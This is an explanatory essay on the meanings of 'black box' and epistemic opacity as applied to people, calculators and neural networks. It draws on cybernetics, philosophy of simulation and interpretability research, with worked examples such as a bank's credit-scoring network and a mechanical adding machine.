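# What "black box" means when applied to people, calculators and neural networks

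## What is a black box?

A black box is a system that someone describes or knows only by what goes into it and what comes out. Engineers first used the term for sealed electrical equipment. People now apply it to human minds, pocket calculators and credit-scoring formulas, and above all to deep neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers argue that if a judge or a loan officer is as much a black box as a neural network, regulators should not demand explanations of the network's outputs that they would never get from the person. Whether that argument works depends on what "black box" means, and the term has had more than one meaning for most of its history.

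### The sealed device

The name comes from the Second World War, when radar engineers shut amplifiers, receivers and filters inside black cases and treated each case as a unit. Adam Elkus points out in *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) that manufacturers also built such boxes to supply a function while keeping the components secret from military or commercial rivals.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, gave the problem its standard form in 1956. An engineer receives a sealed box. She can apply any voltage to its input terminals and read the results at its output terminals, and she has to work out what she can about the contents. Ashby had real cases in mind, such as a secret bombsight that had gone wrong, where someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

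The investigator logs what she does to the box and what it does next, and everything she learns comes from rearranging that log. Ashby imagined a box that had fallen from a flying saucer. It hums at 240 cycles per second when left alone and at 480 once the investigator pushes a certain switch. From a long enough log, she compiles a table with an entry for each combination of input and current state. If each combination is always followed by the same result, the box is behaving like a machine, and the table completely describes that behaviour. If the results vary, she can look for an input she has missed, as a chemist may find a reaction erratic until she allows for traces of chloride, or she can give up on exact prediction and look for regular averages.

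Ashby meant the method to cover people too. A clinician who tests a brain-damaged patient and listens to the patient's speech is doing what the engineer does, and so is a child learning which way to turn a door handle. Ashby also counted a bicycle as a black box, because nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the pedal to the wheel. Almost everything is a black box under so wide a definition, so we learn very little about a person or a neural network by calling them both black boxes.

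In *A General Black Box Theory* (1963), the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge expressed the idea mathematically, writing the box's response as a function of the stimulus. He intended the theory to fit any system that interacts with its surroundings, whether physical, biological or social. He called it "superficial" in the literal sense, because it ignores both the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli. He wanted to find out how far such an approach could go.

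### What the table leaves open

An observer can see a black box's inputs and outputs but not its mechanism. Suppose two sealed devices each accept a whole number. Device A multiplies the number by itself. Device B has no multiplier, so it adds up that many consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1. Both devices output the square of the number, so an observer can't tell from the outputs which mechanism is inside.

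| Input | Inside device A | Inside device B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 | 16 |

Devices A and B give the same answer for every input. When the input goes up from n to n + 1, the output of device A rises by (n + 1)² − n², which is 2n + 1, the next odd number that device B adds. An observer therefore can't tell the devices apart by their answers alone. She might be able to by timing them, because adding a thousand odd numbers probably takes longer than one multiplication. But then she has added time to her table as a new output, and an engineer could remove that difference by building a device A that waits.

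Device C computes n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4). For inputs 1 to 4, one of the brackets is always zero, so its answers match those in the table. For input 5, it gives 25 + 24 = 49, while devices A and B give 25. Someone who only wants square numbers can use either A or B, but C would give her some wrong answers, and she would not discover this by testing only inputs 1 to 4.

Two different physical systems can behave identically. Ashby described a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right settings, the two give identical readings for any sequence of inputs, so nobody can tell them apart if their inner parts are covered. In a passage added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, contrasted the black box with a "white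 box", a network that engineers have built to a known plan. He fed the same random electrical noise to a black box and to a bank of white boxes, and let feedback adjust the strength of each white box until their combined output matched the black box's. The result does the same job as the black box, though its insides may be nothing like the original's.

The same gap worries people who test AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations, one relying on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. The behaviour can only be identical on the tests so far, since a shortcut that never failed would not be brittle. This warning is about device C. Device B raises the separate question of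 whether the mechanism matters even when the outputs are right every time. It usually doesn't for a calculator, but it may for a decision about a person, because two officials can refuse the same applicants, one on the evidence and the other out of prejudice.

### From method to complaint

In the uses so far, the investigator ignores what is inside because she can't see it or, as is common, because she doesn't need to. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of a city treated as a source of pollution. Anyone could trace fuel to particular buildings and smoke to particular chimneys, but the total fuel entering the city is enough to estimate the total carbon dioxide, and the simpler description is easier to work with. Software engineers doing "black-box testing" likewise check a program's outputs and ignore its code, even when they could read it.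 Barez and colleagues still use the term this way when they say that purely behavioural research treats a model as a black box.

Scientists have also used "black box" for an early stage of a theory that they hope to move beyond. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson described theories as moving from black box to grey box, where some structure becomes visible, and then to glass box.

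The complaint that people can look inside a system and still not understand it is older than most discussions of AI suggest. An essay in Eurozine, a European cultural magazine, traces it to Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people might take so long to understand what a machine was doing that their criticism would come too late. In 1964 the novelist Stanisław Lem went further and wrote that cybernetics could produce devices whose structure nobody would understand. Bunge's paper appeared between the two, so the method and the complaint have coexisted from early on. In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed that programmers of large systems could not foresee how all the parts would interact, and that several people often wrote a program together without any of them understanding the whole. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that institutions were relying on programs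 no one understood any longer, so no one could know the criteria behind the resulting decisions.

Weizenbaum was talking about ordinary software that people had written line by line. One of his later examples, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, ran to about ten thousand lines, which is small by present standards. He thought the trouble came from size, age and staff turnover, and no machine learning was involved. The better-known modern case, which did involve machine learning, is the program Chris Volinsky's team built for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Volinsky admitted that the program had become a black box. According to the Eurozine essay, he later said that the final version combined more than 800 models and that there was no way to understand it fully.

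A black box no longer needs a physical casing. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that the hardware of most computers doesn't physically prevent anyone from looking inside, yet people reasonably call the systems opaque. The term also still covers secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a distinction by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin between models too complex for anyone to follow and models whose owners won't show them to outsiders.

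The term also has a political use, which draws on both secrecy and complexity. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, say this use combines two claims: that we do not know how an algorithm works, and that our ignorance blocks public scrutiny. They credit the legal scholar Frank Pasquale with popularising the phrase in 2015, for systems where we see inputs and outputs but "cannot tell how one becomes the other". They doubt that opening the box is the remedy, and mention gig workers who learned to game a ride-hailing company's surge pricing without seeing its code. Those drivers were using Ashby's method, apparently with some success. It helped them predict prices, but it would not have shown them whether the company had a defensible reason for any particular price.

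### Boxes that nobody needs to open

The French sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" in a different sense, to describe how scientific and technical work becomes more obscure as it succeeds. Once a machine runs well, its users look only at its inputs and outputs. They stop asking about the inside, though it is neither sealed nor baffling, and start again when the machine breaks.

If nobody needs to understand how a device works, after a few decades hardly anybody may be able to. The Eurozine essay describes Scotland's largest telescope, at St Andrews, which engineers have modified repeatedly over more than fifty years. Its documentation is scattered and incomplete, and the telescope depends largely on one retired computer scientist who has studied its layers in his spare time.

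An aircraft's flight recorder is also called a black box, though it is usually bright orange. This use of the term means nearly the opposite of the others, because the recorder exists so that investigators can find out afterwards what happened on board.

### Three decision-makers

Arguments about opacity usually compare a person with a neural network. A calculator or a fixed scoring formula is a useful third case because it is a machine, but somebody wrote down every step it follows.

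When a person such as a loan officer makes a decision, she settles on one of several options, usually based on considerations she could mention if asked, though she might not mention the ones that really moved her. She is hard to study by the cybernetic method. An electrical box has a few terminals, but the inputs to a living thing include, as Ashby noted, every condition that directly affects it. The loan officer's inputs include the application form and perhaps a bad night's sleep and the last applicant she saw. She also learns, so an investigator who wants to repeat yesterday's test cannot return her to the state she was in then.

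A calculator does not decide anything in that sense. It turns 7 × 8 into 56, and whoever uses the result makes any decision. A scoring formula comes a little closer. The Eurozine essay describes one that its author wrote in 2008 to stop a Twitter program from following spammers. The formula consisted of yes-or-no questions about each account, such as whether more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contained a link, or whether its profile included words like "free" and "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no took one away, and the program treated any account with three or more points as a spammer. "Decision" here means that a total reached a threshold. A person chose the questions, the points and the threshold beforehand, and anyone with the code can read them.

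Training lets a program set the points itself. Wiener describes an early case, a checkers program from IBM's research laboratories. At first it gave fixed weightings to considerations such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picked the move with the highest total. At times it recalculated the weightings from games won and lost. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had chosen the considerations himself, so each weighting still had a plain meaning.

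A neural network takes this further. It consists of units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data as numbers, the output layer holds the result, and hidden layers lie between them. A network with more than one hidden layer counts as "deep", as Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, explains. A typical unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum on, with zero in place of any negative sum. For two inputs the formula is

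max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −1, and inputs of 3 and 1, the unit passes on 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. With the inputs swapped, the sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. Every unit is about this simple. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them one by one.

Training sets the network's weights, which begin at more or less arbitrary values. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this process, often many millions of times. The smallest possible network has a single weight w and outputs w × x. If x is 2, the target is 10 and w starts at 3, the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) ×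 2 = −16, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The output is now 7.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps move w towards 5, where the error is zero.

The targets can come from examples that people have labelled, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the target in the first stage of training is the next piece of a text. Other networks learn from a broader goal, such as winning at Go. Barez and colleagues say that in every case people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. Training also determines what the hidden units respond to, so programmers no longer choose even the considerations.

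The network's "decision" is a number that somebody has agreed to act on. A bank's network might output a 0.83 chance that an applicant will default, and the bank rejects the application because it refuses anyone above 0.8. People chose the training examples, the target and the cut-off, but nobody wrote the rule that led from this applicant's details to 0.83.

Müller compares such a system to the human mind as behaviourists see it, with a black box between input and output. This comparison joins two of the meanings above. Behaviourists are psychologists who study only stimulus and response, and they leave out the inside of the mind on principle. An engineer can read every weight in the network and still not know why it produced 0.83. The calculator fits neither description, since its designers understand it and most of its users have never wondered how it works. Philosophers have tried to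 describe what these cases share by what a given person does not know about a process, which is roughly how Paul Humphreys defines "epistemic opacity". This leaves open whether the loan officer, the calculator and the network are opaque in the same sense, or whether the term covers three different kinds of ignorance.

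## How can opacity be defined, and opaque to whom?

The term "epistemic opacity" comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied to two critics who thought simulations raised few new philosophical problems. He argued that scientists rely on simulations that run through too many steps, too quickly, for any person or team to examine and justify them all. Scientists had long divided work among colleagues so that no one person followed all of it, but with simulations no group followed all of it either.

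### Humphreys' two definitions

Humphreys gave a weaker and a stronger definition. Both concern a process and a knower, X.

- The process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.
- The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

In symbols, let R be the set of relevant elements, and let K(X, e, t) mean that X knows element e at time t. The process is opaque to X at t when

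∃e ∈ R: ¬K(X, e, t),

so a single missing element is enough. It is essentially opaque to X when no state of knowledge that X's nature allows would cover the whole of R.

Under the stronger definition, a process can be opaque to X even if no single element is beyond X. Suppose a simulation performs a trillion additions and a person can check one per second. She could check any of them, but checking them all would take her more than 31,000 years. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, reads Humphreys as saying that the computation as a whole is out of reach, though the single steps may be perfectly clear.

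A process is something that happens, and Humphreys does not count a file of code as a simulation until a machine runs it. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro concludes that algorithms and equations are not opaque as such, and that only a particular process that uses them can be. "The bank's network is opaque" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the process. It could refer to the run that turned one applicant's details into a 0.83 chance of default or to the training that set the weights, and someone may know a lot about one and very little about the other.

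The knower can be a person, a group or something nonhuman. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys allowed for a kind of science that AI systems could follow but people could not.

Opacity can change over time because people learn and makers update their systems. San Pedro notes that a process may be opaque to someone now and transparent to her later, once she has studied it. *Update Opacity* (2026) deals with AI systems whose makers alter them without changing their names, so that the same input gives a different output. A user who had worked out how the old version behaved does not know how the new one does.

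The difficult word in the stronger definition is "nature", which San Pedro takes to mean capacities that stay fixed over time. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik reads the impossibility as practical: it depends on the knower's time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce what she cannot know. Greif similarly holds that a process is essentially opaque only as long as the knower has no realistic means of overcoming her limits. Humphreys' own paper fits the practical reading better, because he said that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. On this reading, an essentially opaque process may not stay opaque, so anyone who thinks that people will never understand neural networks needs a further argument.

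### Opaque to someone

Both definitions mention X, and Zednik concludes that a system can only be opaque to somebody, not in itself. He illustrates this with software that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues. A bank teller enters the applicant's details and reads the result. She needs to know what the fields for income and date of birth mean, and which figure to pass to the back office, where a colleague makes the decision. The software's engineers need to know what happens between input and output to fix it when it goes wrong. An examiner from a regulator has to find out whether the software complies with privacy and discrimination laws. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank makes the decision about. Earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the software are also involved, probably without knowing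 it.

Zednik counts an element as relevant if the knower can cite it to explain another element or the output, so the relevant elements differ from person to person. A printout of every weight might help an engineer a little, but it wouldn't help the applicant.

People often call a system opaque without saying to whom, and Beisbart notes that Humphreys does this too. Beisbart suggests taking such remarks to mean "opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability". This reading is harmless for large simulations, which nobody can check by hand, but risky for a credit-scoring formula that a bank keeps secret. The bank's staff can read the formula and its customers can't, so no average person's knowledge would represent both groups.

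### Which elements are relevant?

Beisbart mainly objects that two parts of the definition are unclear. To "know" a step could mean knowing that it exists, knowing what it is for, or knowing that its result is correct. The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is also unclear, and whether the elements are large or tiny, it is hard to show that simulations are opaque, as Humphreys wanted. In a climate simulation, large elements such as "solve the equations for the year 2050" are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can look up the outcome of each, so the simulation is not opaque to her. She can't know all the tiny elements, such as adding two numbers, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

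Humphreys said that relevance depends on the kind of process, and gave the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step and another finds it too trivial to mention. Beisbart objects to generalising this so that relevance depends on the knower's interests, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. If nothing about the process is relevant to someone, then R, the set of relevant elements, is empty, and she trivially knows every element in it.

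In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition, on which a process is opaque to X when X lacks access to the steps of the *justification* and cannot survey them all. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check by hand whether the computation is correct. The idea is modelled on the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof required a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through in a reasonable time. The revised definition avoids the dilemma because the whole justification is too long to check, however it is divided into steps.

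Beisbart still thinks this definition is too narrow, because someone might confirm that every step was correct without understanding why the steps led to the outcome. He prefers to say that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Müller, however, welcomes the emphasis on justification. A customer who asks why the bank refused her a credit card wants a reason that would justify the refusal, not just a causal account of what the computer did.

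For decisions about people, the simplest solution is to define the relevant facts about a process as those that matter to judging its output. The process is then opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot know, some of those facts. Like Humphreys' definition, this one is relative to a particular knower, but it does not require her to know every step. It also applies to someone who doesn't care about the process, since the facts that bear on whether a refusal was accurate or fair stay the same when she loses interest. The relevant facts still vary with the task, and checking a refusal for arithmetical mistakes requires knowing less than checking it for prejudice.

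Opacity also comes in degrees. San Pedro argues that Humphreys' wording does not require a yes-or-no reading, and that one process may be more opaque than another to the same person. He does not settle how to measure the difference. Counting unknown elements would not work, because one hidden fact, such as a rule against lending to a certain neighbourhood, can matter more than a million unread additions.

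### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo list in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* as intentional, illiterate and intrinsic.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. A lender may hide its scoring formula from customers so that rivals can't copy it and applicants can't game it. Publishing the formula would end this kind of opacity for anyone able to read it.

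Illiterate opacity comes from a lack of training. Anyone who reads code can understand the spam formula for Twitter accounts. Most other people can't, but a programmer could explain it to them in a few minutes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems, since a system may be understandable in principle while the person who has to use it lacks the skills to question it.

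Intrinsic opacity remains even when nobody is hiding anything and the person trying to understand the system is an expert. Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts a great many quantities together to improve a mathematical score, and human reasoning, which uses a handful of considerations that mean something to people. For example, the engineer can read every weight in the bank's network and still can't say why it gave 0.83.

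One system can be opaque for all three reasons. If the bank published its network, it would remove the secrecy, but the applicant still couldn't read the code. If she hired an engineer to read it, they would both still find the network hard to understand because of its complexity.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel examines the opacity that troubles skilled people, setting aside secrecy and lack of training. She divides this opacity by the level at which those people lack knowledge.

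The top level is *functional* transparency, which means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Knowing what the program achieves is not enough, because an observer who knows that a sealed box squares numbers still doesn't know whether it multiplies or adds up odd numbers. Creel's example of functional opacity is genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly swaps and randomly alters parts of candidate programs and keeps those that perform best. The resulting program may be long and unintuitive, and no person devised it. People can also create functional opacity by hand. Climate modellers join many smaller models and get them to run together with "kludges", local fixes that have no basis in theory. After enough of these, the computer may no longer be carrying out the tidy algorithm that the modellers describe.

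*Structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. They had known which calculation they wanted, but not that the code carried out part of it incorrectly.

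*Run* transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with this machine and these data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, corrupting the data even when the algorithm and code are faultless. Creel's other example is the risk score that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many such scores use the number of previous arrests. In a country where police arrest members of one race more often for the same offences, the bias is in the data and can't be found by reading the program.

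Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. This counts against Humphreys's earlier suggestion that someone who can break a computation into acceptable steps will thereby understand it. Anyone with enough patience can trace a program line by line, but she learns little from following one input to one output about how the parts work together on other inputs. Creel also denies that speed causes opacity. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the code and the log afterwards.

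Neural networks have prompted finer distinctions between kinds of opacity. Humphreys later described them as having "representational opacity", according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). Boge and Anders Søgaard distinguish not knowing how a network computes from not knowing what it has learned or how training shaped it.

### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

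Müller sorts cases of opacity by who is ignorant and whether they could find out. In *shallow* opacity, only the users or the decision subjects don't know the reasons for a decision. For example, a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" to refuse her a credit card, although its staff could find out why. Müller regards this as a matter of power, and it can happen with any data processing. In *standard* or "black box" opacity, the analysts don't know the reasons either, and he links this to machine learning. In *deep* opacity, the analysts could not possibly know them.

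Müller's example of deep opacity is a data set with the names removed, whose owner can't promise that nobody will ever identify the people in it. Imagine a file of 5,000 hospital patients that lists age, nationality and diagnosis. Nationality reveals almost nothing about most of them, but if the file contains only one Icelander, a neighbour who knows of an Icelander treated there can find that person's diagnosis. The owner can test for the identification methods she knows about, but not for methods that nobody has invented yet or for other data sets that someone may later combine with hers.

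Deep opacity is a different problem from standard opacity, although the word "deep" misleadingly suggests a worse form of it. The hospital file could be an ordinary spreadsheet that involves no machine learning. Its owner doesn't know what other people may one day extract from it, whereas the bank's engineer doesn't know how an output came about. The engineer could solve her problem completely without solving the hospital's. Deep opacity also differs from Humphreys' essential opacity, because the obstacle lies only partly in the nature of the knower, and some of the missing facts depend on what other people will do.

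### Are refrigerators opaque?

Humphreys' definition seems to make nearly everything opaque, because few people know every relevant fact about anything they use. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applied the idea to large language models, and a reader commented that he did not know how his car, his refrigerator or a Google search worked either.

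Kubyshkina and Petrolo divide an algorithm into input, procedure and output, and call it opaque to anyone who lacks a justification for even one of the three. For example, a facial recognition program is opaque to a user who doesn't know which images its makers trained it on, or who doesn't understand the operations in its hidden layers. It is also opaque to her if it reports that two photographs show different people when she knows they show the same person. They accept that this definition makes the vast majority of the algorithms people meet every day opaque. If so, calling a neural network opaque hardly distinguishes it from other software. Ashby's definition of a black box has a similar problem, because it covers both neural networks and bicycles.

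Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the answer depends on the circumstances. The manufacturer's engineers, not the owner, are responsible for a refrigerator's design, and they know how it works. Another commenter turned this into a test of whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause when a system fails. By this test, an ordinary user's ignorance doesn't make a system opaque. Dairy experts can usually find out why a batch of milk spoiled, and investigators can often work out why an aircraft crashed, though it may take them a long time.

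Schliesser himself restricts X to a responsible agent, whereas Humphreys' X can be any knower. In an earlier post, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser (2026) described opacity as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey the steps of a process in time. He considered this ignorance mostly practical, a trade-off between the value of the output and what it would take to investigate it. His mention of time seems to conflict with Creel's point about speed because they have different situations in mind. A programmer looking for an error can study the log next week, but a log that takes a week to read is no use to a doctor who has to accept or reject a diagnosis within minutes.

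Schliesser's reply works for the refrigerator, but it is too narrow. If only the responsible party's knowledge counts, secrecy is never a form of opacity. A customer whose bank won't explain its refusal would face no opacity, because the bank knows the reasons. Yet she may have to decide whether to appeal, and she can't judge the refusal without some of the facts the bank is withholding.

The test of reconstructing a failure is also limited, because it applies only once somebody has noticed the failure. Sour milk is obvious, but someone who sees only a refusal letter can't tell whether the refusal was wrongful.

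It is better to count everyone who has to judge the output, including those who must answer for it, check it or may want to contest it. A refrigerator's opacity still doesn't matter, because its owner can judge it with a thermometer, without knowing about compressors. Search engines are a mixed case. Someone looking for a recipe can judge the results by reading them. A shopkeeper whose website has dropped off the first page can't tell from the results whether her ranking is fair, so the opacity of the same search may matter for her but not for the cook.

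Making someone responsible for a system does not guarantee that she knows enough about it. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen considers the proposal that a scientist and an AI application form one extended agent, in which the scientist takes responsibility for the whole even though the AI part is opaque to her. A bank manager who signs off on a network's refusals would be in much the same position, and her ignorance would matter because she is responsible for them.

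### Five questions for comparing cases

If someone claims that two decision-makers are opaque in the same way, we can ask five questions about each: which facts are unknown, to whom, at what level of description, why, and what would remove the ignorance. The answers can differ even within a single case. The table applies these questions to the bank that refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 0.8, and whose network estimated one applicant's chance at 0.83.

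| Question | The refused applicant | The bank's engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts are unknown? | What figure she received, where the cut-off is, and what counted against her | Why the network gives 0.83 for these details |
| To whom? | Someone deciding whether to appeal | Someone who must judge whether the figure is sound |
| At what level of description? | The bank's policy and the details on her form | The rule that the network learned in training |
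| For what reason? | Secrecy about the figure and the cut-off; complexity about the rest | Complexity |
| What would remove the ignorance? | Disclosure of the figure and the cut-off; for the rest, an explanation that the bank may not have | Successful research into the network |

If the bank disclosed the applicant's figure and its cut-off, she would learn how narrowly it had refused her, but the engineer would learn nothing. The applicant would benefit from the engineer finding out why the network gave 0.83 only if the bank explained it to her in words she could follow.

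## In what sense is a calculator a black box?

A calculator is a black box only to people who haven't looked inside it or read about it. Its designers can describe every step between the keys and the display, so a puzzled user has someone to ask, unlike the bank's engineer who wants to know why her network gave 0.83.

### Adding 36 and 59

One kind of mechanical adding machine has a row of wheels, one for units, one for tens and so on, each with ten positions numbered 0 to 9. To enter 36, the user sets the tens wheel to 3 and the units wheel to 6. To add 59, she first moves the units wheel forward nine positions. It passes 7, 8 and 9, returns to 0 and stops at 5. As it goes from 9 to 0, a pin pushes the tens wheel from 3 to 4. She then moves the tens wheel forward five positions, and the machine shows 95.

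The designer's specification for each column is a short rule. Let a and b be the two digits in the column and c the carry from the column on its right, which is 0 or 1. The wheel must end on a digit d, and send on a carry c′, such that

a + b + c = d + 10c′.

To add 36 and 59, a mechanical calculator first adds the units. Since 6 + 9 = 15, it shows 5 in the units column and carries 1. It then adds the tens and the carried 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. An inspector can open the machine and compare each movement with this rule. If it shows 85, she can look for the pin that should have carried the 1.

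The rule also gives her more certainty than testing whole sums could. A machine with eight wheels accepts 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, and testing one pair a second would take more than 300 million years. A single column has only 200 cases, because each of its two digits has ten possible values and the incoming carry has two. If every column passes, she can multiply each column's equation by its place value and add the results. For 36 and 59, the units column gives 6 + 9 = 5 + 10, and the tens column gives 30 + 50 + 10 = 90. When she adds these, the carry of 10 cancels, leaving 36 + 59 = 95. The same cancellation works for any two numbers whose total fits on the wheels.

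This argument depends on knowing that the machine consists of columns that affect each other only through the carry. Someone who saw only the display could not make this argument, because as far as she knew, the machine could be like the sealed device that squared every number correctly up to 4 and gave a wrong answer for 5.

The user may know none of this. That does no harm for small sums, because she can check a result like 95 with a pencil. For long sums she relies on the makers and on whoever tested the machine. Her reliance resembles scientists' trust in instruments that people can examine, which Eamon Duede describes in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

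### Prony's workers

The parts of a calculating process can also be people. In the 1790s, as France adopted decimal measures, the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous mathematical tables. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described the project in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others turned them into numbers and prepared the sheets. Sixty to eighty workers then filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting. Babbage reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew no other mathematics, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

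Their method used the differences between neighbouring entries in a table. Suppose a worker has to continue a list that has reached 16, and the last step was 7. Her instructions are to add 2 to the step, then add the new step to the last number in the list. She writes 9 and 25, then 11 and 36, then 13 and 49. Like the sealed device that added up odd numbers, she is producing square numbers, and she can do this without being told that they are squares.

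Her supervisor knows that the tenth entry should be 100. A slip at the fifth entry would make every later one wrong too, so he can check the whole run by looking at the tenth, unless two slips cancel out. Babbage noted that the second group could verify the workers' results without repeating the work or even looking at all of it.

Babbage modelled his engine on Prony's arrangement, in which each worker could be blind to the whole but a well-trained mathematician could, in principle, check every step. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on Schliesser's blog, suggests that this example helps explain why opacity was not a central worry in the early history of computing. The post contrasts it with Adam Smith's remark that the number of people whose labour goes into a day-labourer's ordinary possessions "exceeds all computation". Those people are also blind to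 the whole, but no organiser has a plan of it. Ignorance among the workers therefore doesn't make a process opaque to everyone. In the same way, the designer of a calculating machine can understand how it adds even though its gears have no understanding of addition.

### A chip without its specification

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what investigators can learn about a device when they have almost everything except the designer's account of it. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record what each one did. They ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as the chip's behaviours. Then they analysed the chip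 with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

One method was to disable each transistor in turn and see what stopped working. For 1,565 of them it made no difference, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. For some of the rest it stopped only one game, because that game happened to need a circuit that the others didn't. These circuits do simple jobs, such as adding two digits, so it would be a mistake to call their transistors "Donkey Kong transistors".

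They also looked for transistors whose activity followed something in the outside world, as some brain cells respond to lines at a certain angle. Several transistors switched in ways that varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the chip's designers hadn't intended any of them to represent brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of whole regions, they found rhythms like those in recordings from brains. A search for patterns across the entire chip did better, picking out the clock signal and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. But none of the methods identified the parts an engineering student would learn about, which are an arithmetic unit, a few registers that hold numbers, and circuits that decode instructions, or showed how these work together to run a program.

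Jonas and Kording's study shows that an investigator can have a complete wiring diagram, a complete record of activity and the power to disable any part, and still draw false conclusions about what the parts are for. Jonas and Kording could recognise those conclusions as false because they could check them against the chip's design. The study doesn't prove that nobody could work out a processor from its wiring and activity. Jonas and Kording let the games run, whereas an engineer following Ashby's advice would have fed the chip chosen instructions and would probably have got further. Brains also differ from chips, since the loss of one neuron rarely stops anything.

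Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, borrows two terms from logic to distinguish ways of understanding a system. People understand a system "intensionally" when they know what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it to do that and why they chose that method. They understand it "extensionally" when they have measured its inputs, outputs and effects. The processor study used an enormous amount of extensional data and set intensional knowledge aside. Kroll argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody always decided that it was fit for some purpose and had reasons for thinking so. He considers the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error that blames a tool for people's choices.

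This is convincing for a calculator, whose designers worked out every step, but less so as a general rule, because designers can know exactly what they wanted and be wrong about what they built. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The engineers had meant the division circuit to use a table with about a thousand entries, but five were missing. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.3337, when the answer is about 1.3338. Reading the specification would not have revealed this error, but everyone could agree that it was an error because the specification defined the correct result.

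### What counts as a malfunction?

Those Pentium chips had no broken parts and did exactly what their circuits made them do, so the fault was that the circuits differed from the engineers' plan. Saul Kripke made a general version of this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

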